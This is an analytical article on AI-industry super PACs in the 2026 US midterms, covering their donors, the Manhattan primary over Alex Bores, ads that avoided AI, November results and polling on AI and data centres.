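### Two networks with AI money

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The group wants light regulation and preemption of state AI laws. Its founders borrowed the cryptocurrency industry's plan of raising a very large sum and showing politicians that it could be used to help allies and hurt opponents.

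Its rival, Public First, supports stricter safeguards. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $40 million from Anthropic, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports. Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million. Each network spends through one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

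A voter who dislikes AI companies could reasonably object to both networks. Public First's supporters can say that a firm asking for rules on itself is acting against its interest. Sceptics can reply that a large firm may be able to cope with rules that would hamper its rivals, and Verasight's survey suggests that many people would side with the sceptics. The split between the networks was not one between industry and the public, and both backed Donalds in Florida. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for him before he endorsed the state rules its donors oppose.

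### The Manhattan primary

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of that went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores co-authored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Estimates of the spending on his behalf range from $13 million to $19 million, depending on which committees the reporter counts.

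Much of the argument was about immigration enforcement and billionaires. Bores once worked for Palantir, a data-analysis company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and says he left because of its ICE work. The Democratic arm of Leading the Future, a network funded by AI investors, ran an ad saying "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE," although one of Palantir's founders had supported Leading the Future. The Democratic arm of Public First, a network with ties to an AI company, answered with an ad about "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat, according to NBC News. Both networks evidently thought that blaming rich companies and their owners would work on Manhattan Democrats, and neither based its attack on AI.

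Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, so the primary gave voters little chance to reject AI regulation. A $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also helped him. On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He could attack both because neither had spent heavily to elect him.

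Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may well have helped, but Bores also had at least $13 million of support, and polls could not show the ads' effect. Months before the vote, Public First's poll had Bores leading with 20 percent, while Leading the Future's had him at 11 percent, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

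Elsewhere in the primaries, super PACs focused on AI or cryptocurrency usually got the result they wanted. White, in *Election results*, counted 88 seats where they had spent money and found that they succeeded in 80, failed in four and had mixed results in four. A smaller share of their dollars, 72 percent, went to the winning side, because the more expensive contests were harder. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech trade group, pointed out to Rogelberg that the AI groups mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win anyway.

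### Advertisements about something else

Public First and Leading the Future together spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, and Curi found that their television and digital ads largely avoided AI. In an early example, an ad supporting Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only "American technology investment" in the race with China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

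A win for Gober is therefore evidence about how well praising Trump works with Texas Republicans. Similarly, if a Public First ad helps a candidate without mentioning safeguards, that isn't evidence that voters support safeguards. Such wins can give a super PAC influence, since a grateful member of Congress may take its calls, but they don't show whether voters like its position. The choice of subject is still informative, because both networks could afford good polling, and Leading the Future would presumably have run ads praising AI if it had expected them to win votes.

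Other groups did campaign on AI, on a much larger scale. The advocacy group Climate Power, citing the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, counted $311 million of ads that mentioned AI data centres, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats paid for $234 million of that and Republicans for $71 million, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC whose focus groups disliked the idea of a bribe, ran ads attacking candidates of both parties for their positions on AI.

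### November

Democrats won the House and several states Republicans had thought safe. After the Bores fight, the AI networks mostly withdrew to safe seats, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The table shows the races Sataua identified as competitive, with the counts as of the morning after the vote.

| Race | Candidate | Support from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
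| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied super PAC, $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Leading the Future, six figures in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
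| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First, $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7%, against an independent |

Party explains the results in this table better than AI policy does. Every Republican in it who faced a Democrat lost, regardless of which network had helped. In Florida, the network that wants strict AI rules backed a Republican, the network that wants loose ones backed a Democrat, and the Democrat won.

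People who think AI companies have become politically toxic like to cite South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". The nickname attacks a politician for her ties to the industry, a common form of the company-blaming argument in 2026 that the message tests had hardly examined. Brad Carson of Public First said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But the industry spent late, on a candidate who was already in trouble, so the spending may have been a response to her weakness rather than its cause.

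Over the whole election, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates and 41 of Leading the Future's 48 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. These totals mostly reflect which races each network chose to fund, so they are weak evidence that voters prefer candidates the industry likes. A hypothetical group that backed 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 percent chance of winning, and eight in toss-up races should expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its ads had no effect.

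### What voters said afterwards

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. But when the Republican firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1 percent. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) summarises a *Newsweek* webinar in which Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, described the poll, but it gives no sample size or question wording. When asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, the same respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. That looks like the general resentment of big business that Blue Rose's questions picked up, recently extended to AI companies.

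If AI was the deciding issue for 1 percent of voters, and all of them switched from a Republican to a Democrat, the margin would change by 2 points. The closest race in the table above had a margin of 3.3 points. On that estimate, AI alone did not decide any of those races.

The estimate may be too low, as Climate Power argues, because a voter angry about a data centre raising her electricity bill would probably have told Cygnal that she voted on the cost of living. Climate Power's post-election poll, by Hart Research, found that voters in battleground districts blamed AI data centres for worsening energy prices more than anything else, including oil and gas companies and Trump. The same voters gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres, an issue on which neither party had led in August. But this is weak evidence that the ads worked, because Climate Power wants Democrats to keep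 campaigning on clean energy, and voters who have just chosen a party tend to prefer it on most issues.

Ballot measures are better evidence about the issue because they don't involve candidates or party labels. On November 3, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the same webinar that Democratic and Republican areas voted similarly on these measures.

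The measures don't show that voters blamed AI companies. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey that asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their communities. Sixty-five percent were opposed, including 52 percent of Republicans. When people explained in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. Many voters would presumably have objected to any noisy warehouse that used a lot of water, whoever owned it.

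### Why a win doesn't identify the message

The August survey also found that opponents of data centres favoured Democrats for the House by 48 percent to 25, and the link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This is the most careful analysis of the election's AI vote, but it can't establish which came first. Some people may have turned to the Democrats because they disliked data centres, while others may have turned against data centres because Trump was promoting them or because the Democrat they already preferred was running ads against them.

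It is hard to tell from the results whether campaigning against tech billionaires helped Democrats, because too much else happened at the same time. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms. In exit polls by CBS News (2026), most voters thought that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision, and CBS called the election a referendum on him. Democrats in the competitive Senate races also raised and spent more than their opponents. El-Sayed and Ossoff campaigned against tech billionaires and won, but many Democrats who hardly mentioned tech billionaires also won.

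Candidates also choose their messages, and those who expect their voters to dislike AI companies are the most likely to attack them. Their results would therefore look good even if the attacks changed nobody's mind. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, both campaigned on unease about data centres in states where companies were building many of them.

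The national swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Guardrails Alliance spent money against Gomez and $300,000 in support of Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. But this is a single race, and an incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

A campaign could get a much better answer by randomly assigning precincts to receive a leaflet attacking AI companies, one about the danger of the technology or one about grocery prices, and then comparing the official results. Apart from the leaflets, the groups of precincts would differ only by chance, and they would share the same candidates, president and war. The first two leaflets would have to mention AI, which the two best-funded networks avoided doing for most of 2026.
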